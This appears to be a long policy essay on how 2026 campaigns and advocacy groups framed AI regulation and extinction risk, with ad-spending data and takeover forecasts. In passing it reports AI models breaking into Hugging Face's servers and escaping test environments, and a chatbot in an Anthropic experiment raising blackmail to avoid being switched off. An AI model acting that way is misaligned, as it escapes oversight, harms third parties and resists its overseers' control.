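People who want campaigns to warn about extinction argue that a candidate who wins on power bills, children or jobs could keep every promise and still leave a frontier developer free to build a system that nobody can control. They know the warning did badly in message tests, but a test can't show whether the people a message persuades will go on to ask for a law that addresses this risk.

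### Matching the reason to the law

The strictest proposals for regulating AI make sense only if the danger is catastrophic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue safely, while people keep using today's safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. A voter worried only about her electricity bill has no reason to want such an agreement. She would be satisfied if data centers paid for their own power, however capable their models became.

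The argument is weaker for Ruth Calder's law, which would require outside testing before release. The attorneys general suing OpenAI already complain, on behalf of teenagers, about inadequate testing, and Nick Penniman wants a federal agency to evaluate models because he distrusts large companies. Participants in Engagious's July dial tests supported testing regardless of whether they feared a future catastrophe.

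But the reason for passing a law affects what regulators test and when. Suppose Congress passes Calder's law after a year of hearings on chatbots and suicide. Regulators would probably have testers pose as 14-year-olds and check the model's answers before a company could sell it. A model could easily pass that test and still be able to copy itself onto outside computers. Testing before sale could also come too late, since models can do harm while they are still being tested, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. A law against loss of control would have to cover what developers do with models inside the company.

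### Saying what you believe

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who think AI may kill everyone should say so plainly, even if they work in policy. Soares thinks that when a speaker seems embarrassed by the idea, audiences treat it as embarrassing too. A modest request can also make the danger look modest. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that Soares describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why anyone who believed that everyone might die would ask only for reports, and he thinks listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive. His summary understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

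Soares cites two Republicans as evidence that the cautious approach failed. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance said it would entrench the large technology companies. Neither was responding to a claim about extinction, so Soares concludes that they saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. A friend who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

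He has better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His essay was partly meant to promote it. Before publication, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not endorse it publicly. Their reluctance matters a lot to a campaign because, unlike the security professionals, they have to face voters.

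Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't. Listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, and keep their real objections to themselves. He also doubted that a stronger SB 1047 would have won over anyone, least of all the companies and investors who had lobbied against it. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill that directly addressed extinction. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have colored his memory.

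Another commenter objected that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent can't honestly just tell the companies to stop, because some ways of stopping might make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently opposed the Shah without knowing what would replace him. The objection is a good reason for candidates to be specific about the law they want, but it doesn't justify staying silent about the risk. If Calder thinks the chance is one in ten, she can honestly say that is far too high.

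A candidate should avoid telling voters that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. People hear that argument about many things and have learned to ignore it. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Soares thinks people who believe the danger is substantial do real damage when they fall back on this argument.

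### If there are only a few years

Paul Christiano's warning, unlike Soares's advice, depends on the danger being near. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the week after the midterms. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions humans make now, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and he saw a meaningful risk within six to 12 months.

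A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. He had changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

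If Christiano is right, a campaign that builds up slowly through other issues may run out of time. Spread evenly over three years, a coin flip is a risk of about 21 percent a year. Suppose a campaign has two options, with odds invented for this example:

| | Ask for a strong frontier law now | Win on other issues first |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes by | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| Chance that Congress passes it | 10% | 40% |
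| Chance of no takeover before then | 79% | 50% |
| Chance that the law arrives in time | 8% | 20% |

The slow option still does better here, because the direct option would need more than a 25 percent chance of passing to beat it. If the risk of takeover were only 1 percent a year, the direct option would need about 39 percent. Christiano's forecast therefore considerably strengthens the case for a direct warning, but which option is better still depends on how much harder the direct law is to pass. Campaigns can also try both at once, an option not in the table.

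Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share this view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. Those employees could act without waiting for an election, so the less time is left, the stronger the case for persuading them instead of the public.

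Campaigns that explain loss of control in advance could make voters less likely to oppose officials' efforts to shut down an AI system that is trying to escape control, even if the explanation wins no votes. Such a system could play governments, companies and citizens against one another, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Christiano said in the lectures that a person on the street might not know whether AI was causing the problem or a government was abusing it.

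Dated forecasts are risky for a politician. If Calder tells voters in 2028 that there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover by 2031, and none happens, her opponent will call her a crank in 2032. She could reply that her forecast also gave a 50% chance of no takeover, but that is a hard point to make in a debate. Experts also disagree about the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in the spring of 2026 that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That was before the summer's break-ins, but Calder would still be safer saying that many leading scientists fear a takeover could happen within years.

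### Telling officials directly

Extinction warnings have had their clearest success with politicians. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, began approaching UK parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. Its *2025 Impact report* describes briefing them on extinction risk "without mincing words". By May 5, 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed its statement. About half of those who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting.

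These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped found. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons. About three staff members did this in 16 months, which is impressive for a subject that had hardly any political support. A campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union signed up more MPs, 87 in about a year in 2011, but it had wealthy backers and a majority of the public already agreed with it.

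The conversion rate probably overstates how persuasive the message is. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who decline, and no one briefed a similar group about child safety for comparison. The statement is also milder than the briefing, so an MP could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. Signatories agree that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs have called extinction risk a global priority, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised.

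On September 8, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban is much harder to support out of politeness than a smaller request, so many of these politicians were probably serious. The letter also came just after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may have persuaded some who would not have signed a week earlier.

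The government refused. ControlAI had mostly briefed backbenchers, who can rarely pass a bill that ministers oppose, while companies had been talking to the ministers. lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies over the period, and about one with ControlAI. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. In November, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

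ControlAI's results outside Britain are harder to judge. Its Canadian lead briefed more than 135 lawmakers, and more than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the Canadian statement, according to Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*. If all the supporters had been briefed, they make up about 30 percent of the lawmakers briefed. In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of roughly one full-time employee. Members of Congress break with their parties more easily than British MPs do, so persuading each one may matter more.

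None of this requires a candidate to mention extinction on television. Calder could win on power bills and hear ControlAI's briefing after taking office. But Soares's experience with his book suggests that officials convinced in private may stay quiet until they think voters will support them.

### Waiting for voters to ask

Polls of how much voters care about an issue may partly reflect what politicians choose to talk about. People often learn what to worry about from leaders they trust, and those leaders had offered little guidance on AI. Tharp, who judged Washington gravely unprepared after the Coxon affair, cites data from the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th in importance to voters but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Barack Obama told donors that September that Democrats should make AI regulation a centerpiece of their agenda if they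 won the House.

The rise in the data suggests the issue has room to grow, but it happened while most candidates were saying nothing about the issue, so news coverage, lawsuits and rising bills are more likely causes than political leadership. Battiston and colleagues found that a warning from an invented politician stopped affecting opinion within about two months. A real leader who repeated the warning to her own supporters might do better, but their experiment could not test that.

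Leaders can also teach voters not to worry. Cruz said, half jokingly, that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. A Republican who trusts Cruz on other matters could easily conclude that the danger is losing to China. If only Democratic leaders campaigned on extinction, they might persuade their own voters but make Republicans more resistant.

### Science fiction, helplessness and interested witnesses

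Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, took some time to learn how to discuss extinction with strangers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he told content creators at an event in Berkeley that technical terms mean nothing to people, but that they ask to hear more when he says "I think we might all die." His experience counters the objection that the subject is too strange to raise, but people who are curious in a bar or an Uber won't necessarily vote on the issue.

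A video can also hold an audience's attention without convincing anyone. ControlAI paid for an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, but its host, Hank Green, says he leans toward thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly. People who already know the idea from films may watch a video about it for the same reason they watched the films.

The complaint about helplessness is that frightened voters have no way to act on their fear. ControlAI therefore follows its warning with one demand, a ban on superintelligence, and gives supporters tools for writing to politicians. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to meet. A candidate can offer voters a more direct action,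 voting for her and the law she has named.

Campaigns about extinction can't point to a victim like Adam Raine, since nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. Christiano made the risk personal by telling his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This is vivid, but Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people turn away from reminders of their own death. Hugging Face is a real victim of a loss of control, but few voters will feel much sympathy over harm to a company's servers.

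The choice of witnesses is the easiest of these problems to fix. When company leaders warned in September that their own systems could endanger humanity, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain. A warning can advertise a product's power and support rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. ControlAI's statement includes company chiefs among its authorities, so it invites the same suspicion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees a related danger in safety advocates who are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

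A warning is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen, asked for a halt to work that OpenAI depends on. Coxon gave up his equity. Calder could quote either of them, or Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, and leave out Sam Altman.

### Is it dishonest to campaign on something else?

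Politicians often give some of their reasons and leave out others. A senator might support a new hospital because her brother died in an ambulance, but talk about the nurses it will employ. She isn't lying if she does care about the nurses.

Calder is in the same position if she believes both that data centers should pay for their own power lines and that AI could escape human control. She thinks loss of control matters more, but she puts the power lines in her ad and the testing law in her policy paper. When a reporter asks why she wants the law, she says she is afraid of losing control of these systems. She has chosen which of her sincere reasons to advertise, and anyone who wants to know what she will do in office, and why, can find out.

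A candidate who campaigns on power bills would be deceiving voters if she didn't care about those bills, or if she falsely told a reporter that she had never worried about extinction. It would be worse to promise a child safety law and slip in a clause meant to halt the training of frontier models, because she would be using votes cast to protect teenagers for something her supporters had never considered.

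The reason Calder gives voters should therefore justify the law she intends to pass. Child safety can justify testing chatbots with teenage users, but not a pause in AI development. If she means to vote for a pause, she has to tell voters about extinction so they can judge what they are supporting.

Soares sets a higher standard than this for people who think superintelligence is the pressing danger. He considers it a failure of courage when they talk about bioterrorism instead because it seems more acceptable. His reasons are largely practical. He thinks this wastes time, confuses officials and damages the speaker's credibility when she later raises her real concern. But he accepts that people who have stated their view plainly can work with others wherever their interests overlap. By that standard, Calder could run her ad about power bills as long as she didn't hide her other concerns.

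Committees have less opportunity to be open, because viewers can't question an ad. Public First has made public its belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but someone who sees a thirty-second ad about chatbots won't learn that. The network can't fit its whole outlook into every ad, but it can state its main concern prominently on its website and in interviews. Doing so is also in its own interest, because opponents used the report about Coxon's publicists to discredit him and would also try to discredit a committee that seemed to be hiding its purpose.

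Campaigners can mislead people by exaggerating catastrophic risk as well as by hiding it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success at first with one on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmail to stop people from switching it off. The video reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. A candidate who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely but tells donors that AI will kill their children is also hiding her real view.

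## What did pro-regulation campaigns say in 2026?

In the 2026 primaries, pro-regulation groups mostly didn't warn voters about either catastrophic risks or everyday harms from AI. Public First and its rival, Leading the Future, both ran ads that didn't mention AI. Voters heard more about AI in the summer and autumn, mostly in complaints about data centers, and by then most of the messages about it came from candidates and party-aligned groups.

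### AI money and ads about Trump

Public First's network supported Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican running for the House in the San Antonio area, and Colin Allred, a Democrat running in Dallas. Its online ad for De La Cruz appealed to Trump's supporters, its ad for Allred appealed to Trump's critics, and neither mentioned AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online video ad campaigns by the investigative group Bellingcat, found the same pattern on the other side. Leading the Future's arm for Republican voters called Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Its arm for Democratic voters promoted Ben McAdams in Utah as someone who "fought back against MAGA".

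Koltai took these examples from Google's public archive of political ads, which doesn't cover broadcast television. Reporters who looked at television ads found much the same. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most ads from AI-funded committees in Texas didn't explicitly mention AI. In *'I got crushed'*, a June report for the *Los Angeles Times*, Wieder (2026) came to the same conclusion about both networks nationally. One of his examples is Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah. A super PAC in Public First's network spent more than $950,000 on her primary, and said it backed her as someone who had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. An ad supporting her instead quoted Trump as saying, "Celeste Maloy will never let you down."

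Ads like these resembled other campaigns' ads, many of which mentioned Trump. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) covers broadcast ads in House and Senate races from January 2025 to June 2026. Over 70 percent of Republican candidates' ads mentioned him.

A committee that supports AI regulation has good reasons to run ads about other subjects. Suppose Public First has $500,000 to spend on Ruth Calder's primary, where her opponent is against all rules on AI. If 3 percent of primary voters choose mainly on AI, an ad about AI matters a great deal to 15 of every 500 viewers, while an ad about her fights with Trump may matter to hundreds of them. If she wins, the committee gets her vote for a testing law whichever ad it ran. Calder will also know who helped her, as Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice,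 told the Tribune that candidates typically take note of who spends on their behalf.

Viewers of an ad about AI may also ask who paid for it. This is an obvious worry for Leading the Future, which opposes rules that most voters want. Public First's cause is popular, so it must have had other reasons for avoiding the subject. It may have feared that its links to Anthropic would undermine its message, or found that the candidates sounded too similar. Maloy and her opponent, for example, had both voiced concerns about a large data center planned near the Great Salt Lake.

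The drawback is that voters never hear the argument. Calder would enter Congress without having promised them anything about testing, and if companies lobbied against her law, she couldn't say that people had voted for it. Some candidates' websites partly made up for this. Allred's site had a Claude-based chatbot in the form of his puppy. Visitors who asked it about his plans for AI learned that he wanted federal rules that left state laws in place.

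AI was more prominent in the campaigns when measured by spending than by number of ads. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went into the New York primary in which Alex Bores ran on the AI safety law he had sponsored, and both sides talked about AI there. Public First's ad said that Bores "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law to "hold big tech accountable". Leading the Future, which opposes laws like his, also appealed to concern about AI safety for children. It brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022, and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

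### Counting the data center ads

The largest spending figure comes from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, report that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative. When asked, AdImpact couldn't identify any commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers.

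Three other counts give a rather different picture of who ran these ads. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (MPR News, 2026) includes an NPR analysis of AdImpact's figures for January to August. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the political strategy firm Absecon Group's count of digital ads. *The AI Election* (2026) comes from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants tighter control of large technology companies.

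| Who counted, and when | Which ads | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact, January to August | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | $45 million | $21 million | $22 million |
| AdImpact, general election | Ads about data centers | $173 million | $140 million | $28 million |
| Absecon Group, 2026 up to September | Meta and Google ads mentioning data centers, from Senate races down to city councils | 717 campaigns, $3.26 million | 342 campaigns | 236 campaigns |
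| Tech Oversight Project, July 1 to October 30 | Broadcast and digital ads on "tech accountability" in races for governor, House and Senate | 136 races, about $60 million | 125 campaigns | 28 campaigns |

Republicans account for half of the spending through August but only a sixth of it in the general election. The early split was even largely because of Georgia, which received more than half of the Republican money through August. Six of the nine ads in its governor's race attacked Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, before his party's primary. Outside Georgia, Democrats were already spending nearly twice as much as Republicans. Republican spending was slightly higher in the general election than through August, while Democratic spending was almost seven times as high.

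The Absecon count includes hundreds of candidates for local office. A Republican running for county commissioner doesn't have to defend Trump's policy on data centers, and may have a data center planned nearby. Greenwood's figures by party add up to 636, the same as the number of campaigns that criticized data centers or called for more regulation of them, so they probably cover only the critics, including 236 Republican campaigns. Only 10 campaigns of any party defended data centers. But most of the 717 campaigns spent less than $500 each, and the five biggest spenders accounted for 43 percent of the money. Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio spent the most, $437,238.

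Tech Oversight's ratio of more than four Democratic campaigns to each Republican one calls for more caution. Its staff searched the closed captions of television and radio broadcasts for certain phrases, then looked through Meta's and Google's ad libraries, giving priority to candidates and to committees such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters. Both committees mainly support Democrats, so the online search was more likely to find Democratic ads. The group also openly wants Democrats to go further with this message. Still, its ratio roughly agrees with AdImpact's five to one for general-election spending, so Democratic campaigns probably did outnumber Republican ones.

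Tech Oversight's $60 million estimate is almost certainly too low. AdImpact found nearly three times as much spending on ads about data centers alone, though it also counted some state legislative races. Tech Oversight acknowledges that it had no access to AdImpact's data and that its broadcast monitoring missed streaming television.

Even AdImpact's total is a small part of the year's advertising. Koltai puts political ad spending for the election cycle above $11 billion, and data center ads account for at most 2 percent of that, including spending through August. But about $95 million of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. One state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs had more than $4 million of data center ads, split about evenly between the parties. Voters there could have seen such ads every evening, far more often than voters in most other states.

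### What the counts leave out

Tech Oversight searched for "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance", "online safety", "kids online" and similar phrases. The search would count Calder's ad with the retired couple and the data center. If she made another ad in which a scientist warned that AI might kill everyone and nobody mentioned Big Tech, the search would probably miss it. AdImpact's and Absecon's figures would miss it too, because they cover only data centers.

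So none of these datasets can show how rare warnings of catastrophe were. Tech Oversight found some candidates warning of AI's dangers, but lists them among the less common approaches. Tharp checked 26 Senate candidates' websites in September and found that only six named AI as an issue, which is better evidence that few candidates were making the argument.

Tech Oversight's counts are more informative about child safety, because its search terms were well suited to finding ads about children online. The group reports that the most common theme tied Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. It mentions protecting children only as one of several newer themes, alongside pauses on data centers and the use of AI to deny people health coverage. Messages about children had ranked second, behind messages about jobs, in the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues.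 Campaigns may have avoided the subject because opponents could easily agree with them, or because they were already used to running ads about data centers by September.

Tech Oversight argues that campaigns pay for polling and message tests before they buy expensive ads, so it is "profound and decisive" that more than 130 of them reached the same conclusion. The argument would be stronger if they had reached it independently, but many of the Democratic campaigns were in districts where the same party committee had published advice on what to say.

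### Donations, votes and power bills

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, put that advice on a public web page, using redboxes on a large scale. According to Electoral-vote.com's *The DCCC Has Given Super PACs Detailed Plans*, the committee lists 55 races it considers potentially competitive and gives outside groups a plan for each, including which voters to target and where and when to advertise.

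In Ohio's 7th district, the committee wrote that the Republican incumbent, Max Miller, had investments worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in companies promoting AI data centers and had then voted to "expand tax breaks for data center developers and reduce regulations on AI". The phrase "reduce regulations on AI" is the only reference to AI regulation in the passages that Electoral-vote.com quotes from seven districts, and it comes at the end of a paragraph about health care cuts, utility bills, gas prices and the war in Iran.

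Most of these passages accuse the incumbent of taking money from an industry, or investing in it, and then voting for something that raised voters' costs. In Iowa's 1st district the industry is drug companies, and in Pennsylvania's 10th it is insurers and energy companies. Miller's data centers fit the same accusation, which made the subject easy for Democrats to adopt. It also explains why ads about data centers rose in the same year as ads about corruption. Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) found more discussion of government ethics in federal general-election ads than in any cycle since 2012.

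House Majority PAC, the super PAC aligned with House Democratic leaders, used the formula in television ads. *House Dems' Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money* (Shaw, 2026) counted the PAC's data center ads in at least nine House races from late September. The first ad called Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin "Data Center Derrick" and accused him of taking tens of thousands of dollars from the industry. Another accused Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan of taking nearly $200,000 from "data center interests" before he voted for a tax break for developers.

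Over the same period, Shaw reports, House Majority PAC took more than $10 million from donors with financial ties to the data center boom, including a director of Microsoft and the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD. Those donors may have just wanted a Democratic House and tolerated the ads. But the ads imply that a donation explains a vote, and viewers who believe that about Huizenga have reason to suspect the same of Democrats.

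These ads also don't commit anyone to supporting a law. Van Orden's opponent didn't make the "Data Center Derrick" ad, so she could win and then vote for another tax break without breaking a promise. Candidates' own ads commit them a little more. In Alaska's Senate race, Mary Peltola blamed Big Tech's data centers for rising bills. David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor of Wisconsin, called to "make them pay" as the words "Big Tech" appeared on the screen.

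Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, made a different argument in her House race. According to Fortune (2026), she recalled the region's history of coal and shale gas and told viewers that earlier companies had helped themselves and "left us with their mess to clean up". She presented data centers as the latest case and criticized the developers' secrecy and tax breaks. Her complaint that outsiders exploit the place where her voters live is not specific to AI.

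### Republicans against the same buildings

NPR found that both parties were largely making the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need reining in. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, promised in an ad to protect families from "data centers that jack up utility rates", and his PAC spent more than $2.5 million to air it. Some Republicans wanted to go further than most Democrats. Perry Johnson, a candidate in the Republican primary for governor of Michigan, ran a digital ad calling for a moratorium on data centers in the state.

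In Wisconsin, both sides in the race for governor campaigned against data centers. A group supporting David Crowley told voters that he would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, ran ads calling him "data center David Crowley", according to Axios.

Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, thinks the parties argue for this message differently. Democrats can add environmental concerns to the complaint about bills, while Republicans can present themselves as opposing big corporations and a system that neglects ordinary people. A Republican operative who spoke to NPR anonymously said the party's most popular answer is to allow data centers as long as they pay for their own energy. That is close to the ratepayer-protection pledge the technology companies have already signed.

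Republicans who had welcomed data centers mostly avoided the subject. Senator Jon Husted, whom Brown's supporters called "the face of data centers", ran no ads about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee that called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and describes the memo as a plea for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. AdImpact recorded nearly $28 million of Democratic ads about data centers in Ohio's general election and no Republican ones.

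Republican officials used much stronger language in court than these candidates used on television. Idaho's attorney general, for instance, warned of civilizational collapse in the state's suit against OpenAI. A candidate who made that claim in an ad about electricity rates would have to explain how lower bills would address the danger.

### What the pro-regulation committees said

Tomorrow Together, one of the two populist groups, attacked politicians for siding with the AI industry. It launched in September and planned to spend $4 million against four vulnerable House Republicans, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). Its founders were betting that voters were angrier about AI than either party realized. In late October it added $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according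 to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026). The two sums total $6.5 million across six races, less than a quarter of what Democrats spent on data center ads in Ohio alone.

Guardrails Alliance makes a similar argument about AI money against candidates of both parties. Democrats in North Carolina's 1st district also ran an ad attacking the Republican candidate, Laurie Buckhout, for being backed by an AI super PAC.

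This message works only if the industry spends money where the voter lives. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two big AI networks' direct spending had gone into contested general-election races. He attributes their retreat from these races to AI's unpopularity. If he is right, attacks on AI money helped drive it away, leaving the groups that made them with fewer candidates to attack.

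Public First mentioned AI in some of its ads. In February the network's nonprofit launched its first ad, in Tennessee, in support of two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the second bill would write into law the national AI framework that Trump called for in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Public First's website listed preserving states' authority over AI among its priorities. Pairing children with Trump is a sensible way to raise AI safety with Republican voters in Tennessee, but the ad praised a bill that may weaken the state authority the network wants to protect.

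In Nebraska, two critics of the AI industry took opposite sides on Senator Pete Ricketts. In February, Public First's Republican PAC launched ads backing Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. During the general election, a spot from the other critic attacked him for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Both could be fair, because a senator can support limits on chip exports as well as corporate tax breaks. Public First cares mostly about what AI can do and who gets it, while his attackers cared about who profits.

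According to Sledge, Anthropic required that its gifts not be spent on elections. That suits ads about bills better than ads about candidates. But Anthropic could still influence elections, because its gifts free other donors' money for that use. Koltai found that the nonprofit had passed $15.4 million to its super PAC for Democrats and $7.9 million to the one for Republicans.

The network's ad for Bores referred to "dangerous unregulated AI" without naming the danger. His law covers frontier developers' safety protocols and incident reports, so an engineer would think of loss of control or engineered viruses. A parent who had followed the lawsuits would probably think of chatbots. The vague wording lets the ad appeal to both. Unlike an ad about electricity, it also mentions a law that addresses catastrophe.

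### The candidate who talked about extinction

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, warned explicitly that AI could end humanity. On October 13 he published a policy page, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026), which begins with the summer's break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, and then turns to that risk. He wrote that forecasters and whistleblowers put the odds "as high as 10%" within a decade. This slightly understates the best-known estimate, from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had put them above 10 percent.

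El-Sayed called for an immediate freeze on training and releasing the most powerful AI systems and on building new AI data centers. The freeze would end only when independent scientists certified that the systems were safe. He would also permanently ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that makes AI more capable. Developers would need a working kill switch and would have to practice using it. A new cabinet-level agency could inspect laboratories and block releases. Companies would have to tell the government within 24 hours if a system escaped its test environment or deceived its testers.

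His proposals build on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and go further. Several, such as the kill switch and the duty to report incidents, resemble laws that both conservatives and liberals supported in Engagious's dial tests. The pause is not on Engagious's list.

Some of the wording would cause problems as law. El-Sayed wants no further development until guardrails ensure that "all risks to human safety are eliminated", a standard that no car or medicine meets. Read literally, this condition would make the pause permanent. Certification by scientists is a more workable test, as long as someone decides how much risk the scientists may accept. His ban on superintelligence would cover any AI that "could escape human control", which arguably describes the models that left their test environment in July.

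He had started with the populist message. In June, before the break-ins became public, he released his platform, *AI Under Democracy*, which would separate frontier developers from large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and give the public half of their equity. Most of the directors would be democratically appointed, and Americans would receive an AI dividend. The October page repeats these proposals and adds the measures against catastrophe. It presents both as ways to stop a few billionaires from deciding how dangerous AI becomes and making money from the decision.

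El-Sayed wrote that his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering" while having up to $2.6 million invested in companies that stood to benefit from the AI boom. This familiar argument about money gives voters who doubt the extinction forecast a reason to distrust Rogers.

Under public ownership, a board that answers to voters could accept a safety delay that shareholders would punish. But the dividend would also give voters a financial reason to let development continue. Suppose the frontier developers together earned $20 billion a year in profit and paid all of it out. The public's half would be $10 billion, or about $29 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If AI grew until profits were 100 times larger, the payment would be about $2,900 per person, or nearly $12,000 a year for a household of four. A senator who then proposed a pause would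 be asking voters to give up some of that money. Voters would be under less pressure than today's investors, because half of the equity would still be private and a dividend is only part of a family's income.

*AI Under Control* was a page on El-Sayed's campaign website, published three weeks before the election, and such pages reach far fewer people than television ads. But the reason he gave voters matched his law, so a supporter who read the page couldn't later complain that he had hidden what he meant to do.

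## What do the 2026 results say about the messages?

Most of the candidates who promised to stand up to the AI industry won in November 2026, but Democrats of almost every kind did well that night. A swing that large can elect a candidate whose ads didn't help her. Primaries, which included the most expensive AI contest of the year, are a better test in principle. All the candidates belong to one party, so a national swing between the parties can't favor one over another.

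### Two supporters of the same law

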